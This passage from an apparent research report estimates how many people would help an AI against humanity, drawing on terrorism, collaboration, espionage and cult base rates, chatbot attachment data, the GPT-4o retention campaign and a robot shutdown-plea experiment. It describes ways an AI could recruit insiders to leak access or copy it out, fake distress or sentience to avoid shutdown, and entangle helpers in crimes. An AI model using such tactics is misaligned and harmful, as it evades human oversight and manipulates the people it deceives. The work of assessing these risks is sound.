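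For help that breaks the law or requires a serious personal sacrifice, the range is much wider, from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 1,000 as a middle value. The lowest rate is about that of attacks and plots among people willing to kill, and the highest is McCauley and Moskalenko's rule of thumb. The middle value is somewhat below the rates for the jihad poll (1 in 650) and threats to Congress (1 in 430). Both rates are probably too high, because the first assumes that 100 people acted, which is a maximum, and the second counts cases, several of which may involve the same person.

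These rates apply only to people at level 3. For someone who believes that AI is sentient, or would like it to govern, the chance of breaking the law is probably closer to the 1 in 640,000 for QAnon. The result therefore depends more on which opinion the estimate starts from than on any correction for careless answers.

### What could make the rate higher

An engineer might be able to help an AI with a few keystrokes, such as by approving an access request, whereas an attacker usually has to get a weapon, travel and face the victim. Threats show how much effort matters, since people can make many of them from home. Among people who say they are willing, the rate for threats to Congress was about 120 times the rate for attacks and plots. Handing over a password may be even easier than writing a threat, though the penalty could be much worse.

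Unlike the animals in laboratories that activists break into, an AI can also ask people for help. McCauley and Moskalenko suggest that means and opportunity may explain better than motive why so few people with radical opinions act. They give the example of Humam al-Balawi, who wrote violent jihadist material online for months but did not act on it until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. He then blew himself up at a CIA base in Afghanistan. Most people who sympathise with an extremist cause never meet a recruiter, but an AI could talk to millions of people at once, pick out the most sympathetic and tell each of them exactly what to do. However, anyone it asked could report it, so it might have to limit its requests.

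Strong sympathy can lead straight from opinion to action, and McCauley and Moskalenko accept that this challenges their model. They describe a rare type of lone attacker who is socially connected and idealistic, and feels unusually strong sympathy for victims of injustice. Clayton Waagner, who twice shut down abortion clinics across the United States with anthrax threats, turned to crime after holding his stillborn granddaughter and thinking of aborted foetuses. A person convinced that engineers are about to kill a suffering AI might react the same way, especially if the AI were pleading with them.

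### What could make it lower

People who side with an AI against humanity would currently find few others to encourage or admire them. Groups push their members towards action by making their views more extreme, cutting them off from other opinions and rewarding them with status. Formal membership isn't essential, since Zoschak and Keneally could link only 12 of the 92 suspects to a specific group. But many of the others belonged to online subcultures, including some in which violence earns acceptance. An AI's supporters could form a community like this, and a companion chatbot might provide some of the same encouragement on its own.

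Most extremists also think they are protecting some group of people, such as their nation, their religion or unborn children. Someone who helps an AI against people in general puts their own parents and children in danger. A few might expect the AI to spare their family as a reward, or believe that everyone would be happier under its rule. The rest have a reason not to act that supporters of ordinary political violence usually don't have.

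Survey evidence suggests that family can strongly influence people even when the family isn't under threat. Wintemute, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Public opinion on civil war in the USA as of mid-2024*, found that 3.7% of adults thought it very or extremely likely that they would fight if a civil war broke out. Of these, 44.5% said they would become unlikely to fight if family members urged them not to, and 23% said the same about friends. People who didn't expect to fight were rarely open to being persuaded to fight. But relatives can only talk someone out of a plan they know about, and a person helping an AI from a computer might never mention it.

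## Comparing with groups that joined an enemy, a sect or a violent cause

Another way to estimate how many people would side with an AI, without an opinion survey, is to count how many people joined comparable causes in the past and divide by the population they came from. The results differ enormously. About 1 in 40 Norwegians joined the party that governed for the German occupiers in the Second World War, but only about 1 in 3 million Americans have been caught spying mainly out of loyalty to another country or cause. These counts include people who acted without holding any radical opinion, whom a conversion rate misses, but they also include opportunists, who don't meet the definition of a committed supporter.

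### Collaboration in occupied Norway

Germany occupied Norway from April 1940 to May 1945 and ran it with the help of Nasjonal Samling, Vidkun Quisling's fascist party. The Norwegian figures are unusually good because the authorities seized the party's membership files after the war. Statistics Norway's *Statistikk over landssvik 1940-1945* (1954) estimates that just over 60,000 people belonged to the party at some point during the occupation. That is about 2.4% of the population over 15, which the report's per-head rates imply was about 2.5 million.

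Far fewer people did more than join. The authorities found 51,384 people punishable, but membership was the only treason offence for 26,654 of them, and another 105 had committed crimes other than treason. The remaining 24,600 or so, 1% of those over 15, had done something more, such as informing on others, fighting for Germany or profiteering. By May 1944 about 9,000 Norwegians, or 1 in 280, had volunteered for German war service, and the Germans had accepted about 5,000. Most who served joined the Waffen-SS, and 3,600 saw combat with it, according to the Czech Academy of Sciences' *On Norwegian Soil*.

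These people resemble an AI's supporters in that they knowingly helped an enemy of their own community. But the enemy was already in charge, many people expected it to win, and joining could lead to a good job. The party had 6,943 members in October 1940, just after the Germans had banned its rivals, and 23,797 three months later. It seems unlikely that all of the roughly 17,000 new members had become fascists in that time. The Waffen-SS volunteers also had career prospects, since the SS leadership expected them to take important posts in Norway's police and administration after the war.

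Later membership figures are harder to explain by opportunism. In January 1942 Norway's government in exile issued its first ordinance against collaborators, yet the party grew from 34,434 to 41,183 members over the following year. It still had 42,444 in October 1944, when Germany was plainly losing. Some members surely believed in the party. Others may have stayed because leaving no longer helped them much. Prosecutors generally spared only passive members who had left by the beginning of February 1942. An AI that gained followers while it looked strong might keep many of them after it weakened, for the same reason.

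A national average also hides large local differences. In January 1945 party members made up 2.6% of the population in Oppland, where the party had been fairly strong before the war, and 0.4% in Sogn og Fjordane, though both counties had the same occupier and laws. Statistics Norway cites the legal scholar Johannes Andenæs, who observed that people's social surroundings often seemed to determine whether they joined.

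Few collaborators had been criminals before the war. Only 5.6% of those punished had a recorded earlier conviction, though the records were probably incomplete. The share was 44.7% among men in the ordinary crime statistics for 1946 to 1952. A company that checked only for criminal records when choosing people to guard an AI would have accepted nearly all of these collaborators.

### Americans who spied

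Spying is the closest match for an employee who secretly copies an AI's files or switches off an alarm. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the US Defense Department, examined 209 Americans who had committed espionage or closely related crimes. The most common main motive was money, and people who spied mainly for money would not meet the definition of a committed supporter. For 52 of the 209 (25%), the only or main motive was what Herbig calls divided loyalties, a commitment to another country or cause that they put before the United States.

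That category is still too broad for a comparison with AI, because it includes people who spied for a country where they had been born or had relatives, and nobody has such ties to an AI. Herbig also identifies 24 people, 11% of the total, who acted out of ideology or divided loyalties and did not seek payment. Even some of those were probably helping a homeland.

The United States had an average of roughly 165 million adults over those 69 years. The 209 offenders are about 1 in 790,000 of that number, and the 52 with divided loyalties about 1 in 3.2 million. But most adults never had a secret worth passing on, so these rates are a poor guide to people who do. A better denominator is the number of people with security clearances, which has been around four million at a time in recent years. If it was always four million and people kept a clearance for ten years on average, about 28 million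 Americans held one at some point between 1947 and 2015. The 52 would then be about 1 in 530,000, or slightly fewer because some of the 52 had no clearance.

In the example of 1,000 posts from which one person could do serious harm, a rate of 1 in 530,000 gives about a 0.2% chance that at least one holder would help an AI. If investigators caught only a tenth of ideological spies, the chance rises to about 2%. For the true rate to be 1 in 10,000, the lower rate used in that example, investigators would have to have missed about 98% of these spies. That seems high for spying, but an AI might also appeal to people whom no foreign government could attract.

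The appeal of the cause makes a big difference. War on the Rocks' *The Big Breach*, a commentary on ideological espionage, says that between the 1930s and 1945 the Soviet Union had hundreds of American spies who believed that communism would make the world better. If there were 300 of them among about 90 million adults, the rate was 1 in 300,000, about ten times the later rate and over a much shorter period. Few such spies followed, and tighter vetting and disappointment with the Soviet Union could both explain the fall. The earlier spies are probably the best historical match for people who would help an AI seize power because they expected everyone to be happier under its rule.

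Spies also don't always know whom they are helping. Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, gave secrets to a friend, Tai Shen Kuo, who paid for trips to Las Vegas and said the information was going to Taiwan. Kuo was working for a contact in the Chinese government. Bergersen knew that sharing the documents was a crime, but was wrong about who would read them. An AI could similarly pose as a rival company or a friendly government, and people who fell for it would count as deceived, even if they were guilty of theft.

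Among those who began spying after 1990, 60% volunteered, most often by contacting a foreign embassy. Family or friends recruited four in ten of the rest. An AI that approached people directly would depend less on volunteers.

### Volunteers for Islamic State

Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized large parts of Syria and Iraq in 2014, drew volunteers from around the world. *From Daesh to 'Diaspora'* (2018), a study by ICSR, a radicalisation research centre at King's College London, counted 41,490 foreigners from 80 countries who became affiliated with the group. Not all of them were fighters. The total includes up to 4,761 women and 4,640 minors, and some of the children were born in the group's territory, according to a follow-up published by the Combating Terrorism Center. Excluding the minors leaves about 36,900 adults, or about 1 in 140,000 of the world's roughly five billion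 adults at the time.

The rate depends heavily on who counts as a possible recruit. The Straits Times (2019) reported that about 5,900 people came from Western Europe. That is 1 in 68,000 of the region's roughly 400 million inhabitants. Almost all of the 5,900 were Muslims, including converts, so if Western Europe had about 23 million Muslims, the rate among them was 1 in 3,900, or 17 times as high. Only 753 people came from the Americas, Australia and New Zealand combined, or about 1 in 1.3 million inhabitants.

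The same choice arises for AI. If only people who think AI is sentient could ever side with one, and they are 17% of adults, the rate among them would be about six times the rate for all adults, but the number of supporters would be the same. However, applying a rate from European Muslims to every adult in a country would give far too many supporters.

Volunteers for Islamic State fit the definition of a committed supporter better than most Norwegian party members do. The group publicised its killings, so an adult who travelled to join it in 2015 almost certainly knew about them. Most volunteers gave up their homes and risked death or prison. They also had support that an AI's helpers might lack. Many left with friends or relatives, and they joined a community of believers with its own territory. At its peak in late 2014, Islamic State held more than 100,000 square kilometres with 11 million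 residents.

*Beyond the Caliphate* (The Soufan Center, 2017) reports that the flow of fighters almost stopped when that territory shrank and governments got better at catching travellers. Because both happened at once, we can't tell how much of the drop was due to lost enthusiasm and how much to border checks. The difference matters for an AI because its supporters could help from home, where border checks wouldn't affect them.

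### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese sect that released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people. It had begun as a yoga group with 15 followers in 1984. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts its membership in Japan by 1995 at about 10,000, or about 1 in 10,000 Japanese adults. The sect also claimed 30,000 members in Russia, according to the US State Department's *Country Reports on Terrorism 2014*, but a self-reported membership figure is weak evidence of commitment.

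Aum's aims came closer than the other groups' to a cause directed against people in general. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to teach that only followers would survive a coming apocalypse, and later that mass destruction was needed to purify the world. But most members didn't know that Asahara and the inner circle were trying to cause that destruction. Bleek reports that roughly a dozen people in the inner circle personally carried out the crimes. Ordinary members helped, for example by staffing weapons facilities, but probably often without knowing what they were helping with. *Other Violent Incidents*, from Japan's Ministry of Justice, describes 13 criminal cases and likewise attributes most of the attacks and killings to "top followers" acting on Asahara's instructions.

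Prosecutors brought 189 people to trial. Courts sentenced 13 to death, gave 87 suspended sentences and acquitted one (Baffelli and Reader, 2012, *Impact and Ramifications*). So about 2% of Aum's Japanese members faced trial, and about 0.1% carried out the attacks. Using Aum's membership to estimate how many people would knowingly join a mass murder would give a figure 50 to 800 times too high.

Knowledge was a matter of degree, though. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, Asahara mentioned sarin in sermons from 1993, and the sect had songs praising it. A member who sang them and worked in a guarded laboratory might have suspected something without asking. It is hard to say whether such a person helped "knowingly", and an AI's followers could easily be in the same position.

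The 2% also depends on whom the leaders chose to involve, so it may be quite different from the share who would have agreed. The number who stayed after the secret came out is more informative. After the arrests and confessions of 1995, 80% to 90% of members left. If 10% to 20% of 10,000 people stayed, that is 1,000 to 2,000 people, or 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000 Japanese adults. This is probably an upper limit on how many would have gone on helping had they known. Some who stayed may not have believed the charges, and the remaining members later sought to distance themselves from Asahara and renounced violence. But some who left may have been more afraid of the police than shocked by the murders.

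The people who did know often felt no conflict. When Asahara chose Tomomasa Nakagawa, a doctor, to help kill a lawyer who was investigating the sect, Nakagawa felt elated. Aum taught that an advanced believer could do victims a spiritual favour by killing them. Baffelli and Reader point to books by two convicted members which show that the two sincerely believed they were carrying out acts of salvation. People who sided with an AI might similarly see themselves as humanity's friends, so a pollster who asked whether they wanted to harm people would miss them.

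Force and complicity in crimes also kept people in Aum. Members murdered a follower who planned to leave and expose an earlier death, and kidnapped others who had fled. Asahara ordered one man to strangle another follower while senior members held the victim down. Bleek notes that those who had taken part in one crime found it hard to leave because they were already implicated. An AI could trap a helper in the same way, starting with small favours. A helper who continued only for fear of exposure would no longer be a committed supporter.

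### How far the rates differ

The table sets the four cases side by side. The Norwegian denominator comes from the official rates, and the others are round population figures.

| Group | People | Population | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined Nasjonal Samling | 60,000 | 2.5 million Norwegians over 15 | 1940–45 | 1 in 40 |
| Collaborated beyond membership | 24,600 | 2.5 million Norwegians over 15 | 1940–45 | 1 in 100 |
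| Volunteered for German war service | 9,000 | 2.5 million Norwegians over 15 | to May 1944 | 1 in 280 |
| Joined Aum in Japan | 10,000 | 100 million Japanese adults | 1984–95 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Joined Islamic State from Western Europe | 5,900 | 400 million people of all ages | to June 2018 | 1 in 68,000 |
| Joined Islamic State from abroad, adults | 36,900 | 5 billion adults worldwide | to June 2018 | 1 in 140,000 |
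| Stood trial for Aum's crimes | 189 | 100 million Japanese adults | trials from 1995 | 1 in 530,000 |
| Committed espionage, any motive | 209 | 165 million US adults | 1947–2015 | 1 in 790,000 |
| Committed espionage, mainly from divided loyalties | 52 | 165 million US adults | 1947–2015 | 1 in 3.2 million |
| Personally carried out Aum's crimes | about 12 | 100 million Japanese adults | 1989–95 | 1 in 8 million |

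The highest rate is about 200,000 times the lowest. Averaging the rates would be meaningless, because the Norwegian rate would determine almost all of the result. The order does make some sense, since support was most common where the cause already governed and joining was open, and rarest where people had to act in secret and knew they were committing serious crimes.

Different definitions also explain part of the gap. The Cato Institute (2021) identified 1,485 people who spied on US soil between 1990 and 2019, 583 of them native-born Americans. Herbig counts only 67 Americans who began spying after 1990. The Cato count is broader because it includes spying on private organisations as well as on the government, and its native-born Americans alone are nearly nine times Herbig's total.

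### Famous cases and hidden supporters

All of these groups are well known because they attracted many people or did something terrible, and that inflates the rates. Suppose 100 causes appeal for volunteers, of which 99 attract 10 people each and one attracts 10,000. The average is about 110 and the typical cause gets 10, but historians will write about the one with 10,000. Using that cause as the base rate would overestimate the average by a factor of about 90.

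Aum shows the same problem. New religious movements have attracted at least a tenth of Japan's population, and very few of these movements have killed anyone. The 189 Aum members who stood trial were about 1 in 50 of its membership, but they would be about 1 in 66,000 of the roughly 12.5 million followers of all these movements. The second figure is the better guide to a new group if we know only that its members are devoted. Baffelli and Reader also point out that Aum's failure to attract many followers suggests that young Japanese people were wary of such groups.

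Choosing famous cases is sometimes reasonable, however. An AI that came close to taking over would itself be an exceptional case, and it might have got that far partly because it was good at recruiting. The 99 failures belong in the reference class for estimating how many people would help an AI that has just escaped from a laboratory, but mostly not for an AI that already runs a country.

Secrecy, on the other hand, makes the counts too low. Herbig writes that there are undoubtedly more cases of espionage that nobody has uncovered, and some of the spies added to the study since 2008 had begun decades earlier. In Norway, officials first expected a little over 50,000 cases but ended up investigating about 92,000, partly because looking into one suspect often exposed a whole group, especially among Norwegians who had spied for the Germans. Prosecutors dropped about 37,000 cases for lack of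 evidence. If everyone investigated had been guilty, the rate would have been 3.7% of people over 15 instead of 2.1%. Some collaborators may never have become suspects. According to *The Last Word*, a history of Norway's post-war reckoning, many people who had played ambivalent roles later adopted a story of collective resistance.

Secrecy therefore distorts the Norwegian figures much less than the American ones. Even if investigators had missed half of Norway's collaborators, the rate would only double, while the number of American ideological spies could plausibly be ten times the number caught. Fame mostly inflates the rates for the open movements at the top of the table, and secrecy lowers the rates at the bottom, so the true rates are probably closer together than they look.

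### Which cases should count most

Espionage should count most in estimating how many people would give small, secret help, such as leaking a password or copying an AI out of a data centre. It is the only one of the four comparisons in which people typically act alone, from positions of trust, against an employer that is watching for them. A reasonable range for people with access is 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 50,000. The higher rate assumes that nine in ten ideological spies went undetected. The communist spies of the 1930s are a reason to raise the estimate if AI rule ever becomes a popular ideal. A reason to lower it is that Herbig's cases span seven decades, while an AI might need its helper within a particular month.

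How many people would openly support an AI depends on what it already controls. If it has no territory and most governments are hunting it, Islamic State's rate of around 1 in 100,000 is the better guide. The Norwegian rates become relevant only once an AI governs people, since people joined Nasjonal Samling partly because the occupier was already there and might stay. Even then, the 1 in 280 who volunteered to fight is a better figure than the 1 in 40 who joined the party, because many members did nothing further and may have only wanted to keep a job.

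Aum helps to estimate a different number, the share of an AI's open followers who would stay once they understood that it meant to harm everyone. The exodus of 1995 suggests that at least four in five would leave. Aum is the better comparison here because its members learned that their leaders had gassed commuters, who could have included the members' own parents. Norwegian party members could collaborate and still expect their families to be safe, as could most people who spied or went to Syria.

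## Counting people who are already devoted to an AI

*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, or roughly 1.2 million people, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Survey figures are much higher. The Collective Intelligence Project found that 15% of its respondents used AI for emotional support every day, and that more than one in ten would consider a romantic relationship with an AI. Chatbot usage records are a useful check on such answers, and they also cover people devoted to one particular chatbot, whom opinion polls can miss.

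### Attachment in conversations with Claude

In the largest study of such records, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1,499,397 randomly chosen conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for *disempowerment*, which they defined as a conversation leading someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values or does afterwards, so they rated the potential for disempowerment, from none to severe. They also rated four traits that might make it more likely, including attachment and "authority projection" (placing the AI above oneself).

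One Claude model filtered out conversations with little bearing on these questions, such as routine coding, leaving 110,233 for a stronger model to rate. Software then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading people's private chats.

Each of the three severe forms of potential disempowerment occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The table gives Anthropic's published rates and the approximate number of conversations each implies.

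| Severe rating | Rate | Conversations in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1,150 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | 710 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 6,000 | 250 |
| Vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | 1 in 300 | 5,000 |
| Attachment | 1 in 1,200 | 1,250 |
| Dependence on the AI to get through the day | 1 in 2,500 | 600 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 3,900 | 380 |

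Many severely attached users treated the AI as a spouse or soulmate, with a name and anniversaries. Some wrote memory files to preserve its personality between sessions, or moved it between companies' chatbots. One group's summary includes the phrase "I must save him". Another group believed they had a special gift for awakening consciousness in AI systems and took titles such as "Memory Guardian". Claude often encouraged them. Keeping copies of a chatbot's memories is harmless, but an AI that wanted to escape its owner might ask for something similar.

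The study can't show how many users would help an AI hurt people, because the filter also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent. Before the rating began, it would probably have removed any conversation in which someone openly asked Claude how to help an AI attack humanity.

### What the classifier got wrong

The rate for authority projection is the least reliable of these numbers. A severe rating should mean that the user treats the AI as a master, parent or divine guide. Sharma and colleagues sorted 539 conversations rated moderate or severe by the role the user gave the AI. The most common role was expert or mentor, which can include a user who just calls the chatbot "Sensei" while asking for career advice. In the second most common group, users made the AI call them "Master" or act as their servant. This group was larger than the one in which users served the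 AI as their owner or master, so people who enjoy giving the AI orders may account for much of the count.

Role-play probably inflates the count too. The severe conversations included creative role-play and pet-play, in which someone pretends to be another's animal. Sharma and colleagues instructed the classifier to ignore role-play when it rated distorted beliefs, but not when it rated authority projection. They also listed the word "master" as a mark of the severe level, so a person playing a servant could be rated severe because of that word alone. That might explain why severe authority projection was more common than moderate (about 1 in 8,500), while every other trait became rarer as it became more serious.

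The attachment figure seems more reliable. In over half the cases in the group with AI spouses and soulmates, users said the relationship was real and not role-play, though a large minority may have been role-playing.

Sharma and colleagues compared the classifier with a human rater on 50 conversations, using all seven scales. The two agreed exactly 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. This is good enough to reveal broad patterns, but 50 conversations can't show whether most detections of a trait that occurs once in 3,900 are false. In a separate test, the filter also missed cases, discarding 9% of the conversations in which the full classifier found attachment or another of the four traits at a moderate or severe level.

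### From conversations to people

Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation, without following users from one to the next, so 1,250 severely attached conversations could come from 1,250 people or from far fewer. Suppose a share s of users have a trait, hold k times as many conversations as other users, and show the trait in a share h of those conversations. If s is small, the rate per conversation is roughly

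r = s × k × h

and the share of people is r / (k × h). If one in 2,000 conversations shows the trait, the people concerned hold ten times as many conversations as others, and all of those conversations show it, then the share of people is about one in 20,000.

Devoted people may still be more common than devoted conversations, because someone who loves a chatbot may also use it for recipes and spreadsheets. If only one in 50 of a devoted person's conversations shows the trait, the share of people in the same example is one in 400, which is higher than the rate per conversation.

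OpenAI's data fit this second case. OpenAI found signs of heightened attachment in 0.15% of weekly users but 0.03% of messages, so k × h is about 0.2 for messages. If attached users send ten times as many messages as others, only about 2% of their messages show the attachment. For conversations, k × h should be higher, because a conversation counts if even one of its messages shows attachment.

If k × h is between 0.2 and 10, the rate of severe attachment among Claude users is between 1 in 240 and 1 in 12,000. OpenAI's figure, about 1 in 670, falls within that range, though the two companies define attachment differently. The rate of severe authority projection would be between 1 in 780 and 1 in 39,000, before removing any cases of role reversal or role-play.

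### Headcounts for ChatGPT

The Decoder, a technology news site, applied OpenAI's percentages to the roughly 800 million people who were using ChatGPT each week in late 2025. By that calculation, 1.2 million people (0.15%) showed heightened attachment and 560,000 (0.07%) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people show both, so the combined total is between 1.2 million and 1.76 million.

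Many of the 1.2 million could be false positives. OpenAI warns that its system has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary users, about 800,000 of the 1.2 million would be mistakes, leaving about 400,000. But a weekly figure also misses people whose attachment shows only in other weeks.

Signs of psychosis are a poor measure of devotion to an AI. OpenAI's own example is a person who believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts, which has nothing to do with loyalty to a chatbot. A delusion could lead someone to act for an AI, for instance if they thought it was a prisoner asking to be rescued, but that person would count as deceived rather than as a committed supporter.

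### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Some people have already organised to save an AI model. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 until August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. Users protested, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did so despite a second, larger protest, much of it under the hashtag #keep4o.

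By then few people were using the model. OpenAI (2026) said 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which would be at most about 800,000 people if ChatGPT still had 800 million weekly users. The main petition to bring it back had 21,900 signatures in mid-February, according to Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026). Smaller petitions included *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers*, with 1,196 signatures, but the same people may have signed several, so adding the totals could count them more than once.

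The best count of active campaigners comes from *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), which collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag on X between August 2025 and March 2026. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, an average of nearly ten each, so counting messages can make a campaign look much bigger than it is. During a live podcast with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in February 2026, one of the hosts remarked on the thousands of messages about GPT-4o arriving in the chat (Fortune, 2026), but nobody knows how many people sent them.

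The 21,900 signatures equal 2.7% of the 800,000 people who might have been choosing GPT-4o each day, and the 6,270 accounts equal 0.8%. Both are within the 0.2% to 15% range for lawful help based on other causes, and the signatures are close to the middle value of 3%. The match is partly luck, since signing a petition takes a minute and some signers may not have been regular users. Still, this is the only such comparison so far that involves an actual AI.

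Some campaigners wanted to keep GPT-4o for reasons other than companionship. Wu found that, of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% appealed to trust or an emotional relationship, 29% to users' rights, and 28% to the lack of an equally good replacement (a post could give two reasons). *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found attachment in 27% of a smaller set of 1,482 posts and practical dependence in 13%, with some posts showing both. One user complained that losing the model without notice hurt business. So *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) seems to go too far in treating the protest as grief rather than a rational response to losing something useful.

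Attachment was a stated reason in 15% of the posts Wu could classify, and in 37% of those that gave any reason. If the same shares apply to accounts, about 900 to 2,300 people campaigned publicly for GPT-4o because they were attached to it. Counting replies, reposts and posts without the hashtag would raise that number.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* also mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment itself a safety problem. The August reversal supports this, since a fairly small group got a large company to restore a model it had just withdrawn, and this didn't require any planning by the model.

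The campaigners also carried on after hearing criticism of GPT-4o. OpenAI had withdrawn one update because it made the model too flattering, and later presented GPT-5 as an improvement because it caused less unhealthy emotional reliance. Wu records that an OpenAI employee publicly called GPT-4o insufficiently aligned, meaning it didn't behave as its makers intended, and hoped it would die soon. The campaign is a very weak test of whether supporters stay loyal once they know about harm, because the alleged harm was mostly to the users themselves, who could reasonably feel they knew better than the company whether the model was good for them. They also wanted access to a product against its owner's wishes, which is far from siding with an AI against humans.

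### Awakened chatbots, churches and rights groups

Members of AI churches, AI-rights groups and communities built around supposedly awakened chatbots are probably more committed than people who sign a petition, because they give their time. They are also harder to count. The Claude data include people trying to awaken the chatbot, which shows that some ordinary users hold such beliefs, but we can't tell from the data whether any of them belong to a group.

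Any membership total that a church or rights group publishes is self-reported, like Aum Shinrikyo's total for Russia, and just as suspect. An online community's member count usually includes sceptics, journalists and people who joined and never came back. The number of people who pay dues, or who post or attend more than once, would be a better guide to commitment.

Even an accurate count would include worshippers who expect a future AI to be kind to everyone, and campaigners who only want legal protection for beings with feelings. These groups matter to the estimate mainly because they could encourage an AI's supporters to act.

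### Sparing a machine

Experiments can show what people do when a machine appears to want something from them. In *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (2018), researchers at the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes planning a week's activities with a small humanoid robot called Nao and answering its questions. A voice from a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot cried out "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared.

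Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it. Eight of those 14 people said they felt sorry for the robot, and six said they didn't want to act against its will, while a few were curious or afraid of pressing the wrong thing. Whether the robot had been chatty or businesslike beforehand made no significant difference to whether people left it on.

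A 30% success rate is striking for one scripted sentence, although with only 43 participants the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 45%. Participants lost nothing by leaving the robot on, and 30 of them still switched it off. *It was Tragic* (2025) cites later work by Őrsi and colleagues, who found that people with positive attitudes towards robots were more likely to grant such a request. An AI would presumably succeed more often by asking people who already like it.

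People can sympathize with a chatbot even though it has no body. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) describes an experiment in which 244 people labelled pictures with a chatbot that began to make mistakes and blamed its hot, dusty workplace. Participants knew it was an AI. They rated their willingness to help it when it was in trouble at an average of 3.94 on a five-point scale, but helping meant something like correcting a wrong label. Their messages comforting the chatbot were much more supportive when it had a human name, emotional language and emojis. The typical message then scored about 4.4 on a nine-point scale of emotional support, compared with 1.7 when the chatbot had none of these.

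An AI's pleading can also backfire. In an experiment for *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye, and some got replies that used emotional pressure to keep them talking. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), those people stayed longer and sent more messages, but some of the more aggressive replies left participants angry, guilty or creeped out. Longer chats are therefore weak evidence of loyalty, since a person may stay to argue.

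Players in the game with GPT-4o gave up real money to spare the chatbot. But neither that game nor the other experiments made sparing the machine cost a third person money. A researcher could repeat the robot experiment, telling participants that every minute the robot stays on takes a pound from the next participant's fee. If hardly anyone then spared the robot, that would suggest that sympathy for machines quickly weakens when another person loses money because of it. If nearly as many people spared it as in the original experiment, there would be some reason to worry, although taking a few pounds from a stranger is much less serious than helping an AI take over.

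### Attachment as a limit on the estimate

OpenAI's 0.15% is a rough ceiling on the share of people who would side with an AI out of love for it. It is much lower than the ceilings from opinion polls because it counts only users who show signs of unusually strong attachment, for example at the expense of their relationships or obligations. The true share could be higher because the figure leaves out companion apps, whose users are probably more attached than ChatGPT's, and misses people who keep their feelings out of the conversation.

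Attachment is common enough to measure, but nothing in these records shows that attached people would harm others for an AI. The people recorded preserved a chatbot's memories, campaigned against a company's decision or gave up a little of their own money. Some Claude users sent confrontational messages or ended relationships after Claude confirmed their false beliefs, which in a few cases concerned AI consciousness and corporate abuse. They were acting on those beliefs, and most showed no sign of realising that the beliefs were false.

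## Adjusting the estimate for the scenario and the date

The number of committed supporters would depend on the AI, the humans opposing it, and the date. An AI that pleads with strangers to save it from deletion would probably attract more helpers than one that has just shut down a city's hospitals. The rates from polls and past causes therefore need a multiplier. It equals 1 in a middling case, in which the AI is at large today and might win or lose, most of the harm is still to come, and the government opposing it is about as popular as most governments.

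### Victims, winners and visible harm

People help an AI more readily when it seems to be in distress, as the experiment with the robot Nao showed. An AI looking for helpers could exploit this. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts about "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. Some of the experts suggested that an AI with bad aims might falsely claim to have experiences to win empathy, avoid shutdown or gain autonomy. The experts' median estimate was that only 14% of AI systems built for human-like conversation would make such false claims, but this figure matters little if the AI seeking helpers is one of them.

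The AI's chances of winning also matter, just as Islamic State's and Norway's fascist party's chances affected their recruitment, though many of the Norwegian recruits were probably opportunists. If victory looks likely, sincere believers will worry less about prison, but they will also see less need for their own help. An AI that looks unstoppable will also find it hard to pass as a victim, so it can't easily gain support from both impressions unless it tells different people different things.

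Visible harm should greatly reduce support. People can more easily live with knowing in outline that an AI is acting against humans if no one has died yet. At least four in five members of Aum Shinrikyo left after learning what their leaders had done. An attack might also make people less willing to believe that the AI has feelings, since Caviola and Saad's experts listed fear of AI among the reasons people might refuse to believe in digital minds. If the AI hides the harm, it will get more help, but mostly from people it has deceived.

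### When the human side is a tyranny

Siding with an AI looks different if the humans on the other side are trying to enslave everyone else. Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, compares a takeover by an AI with one by a person or small group using AI, and leans towards thinking the AI takeover would be less bad.

Davidson expects a typical future AI to live up to human moral standards better than a typical person does, for two reasons. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish or cruel, and everyday life still does, while developers reward AI systems for being helpful and honest. Developers can also watch AI systems much more closely than anyone can watch a person.

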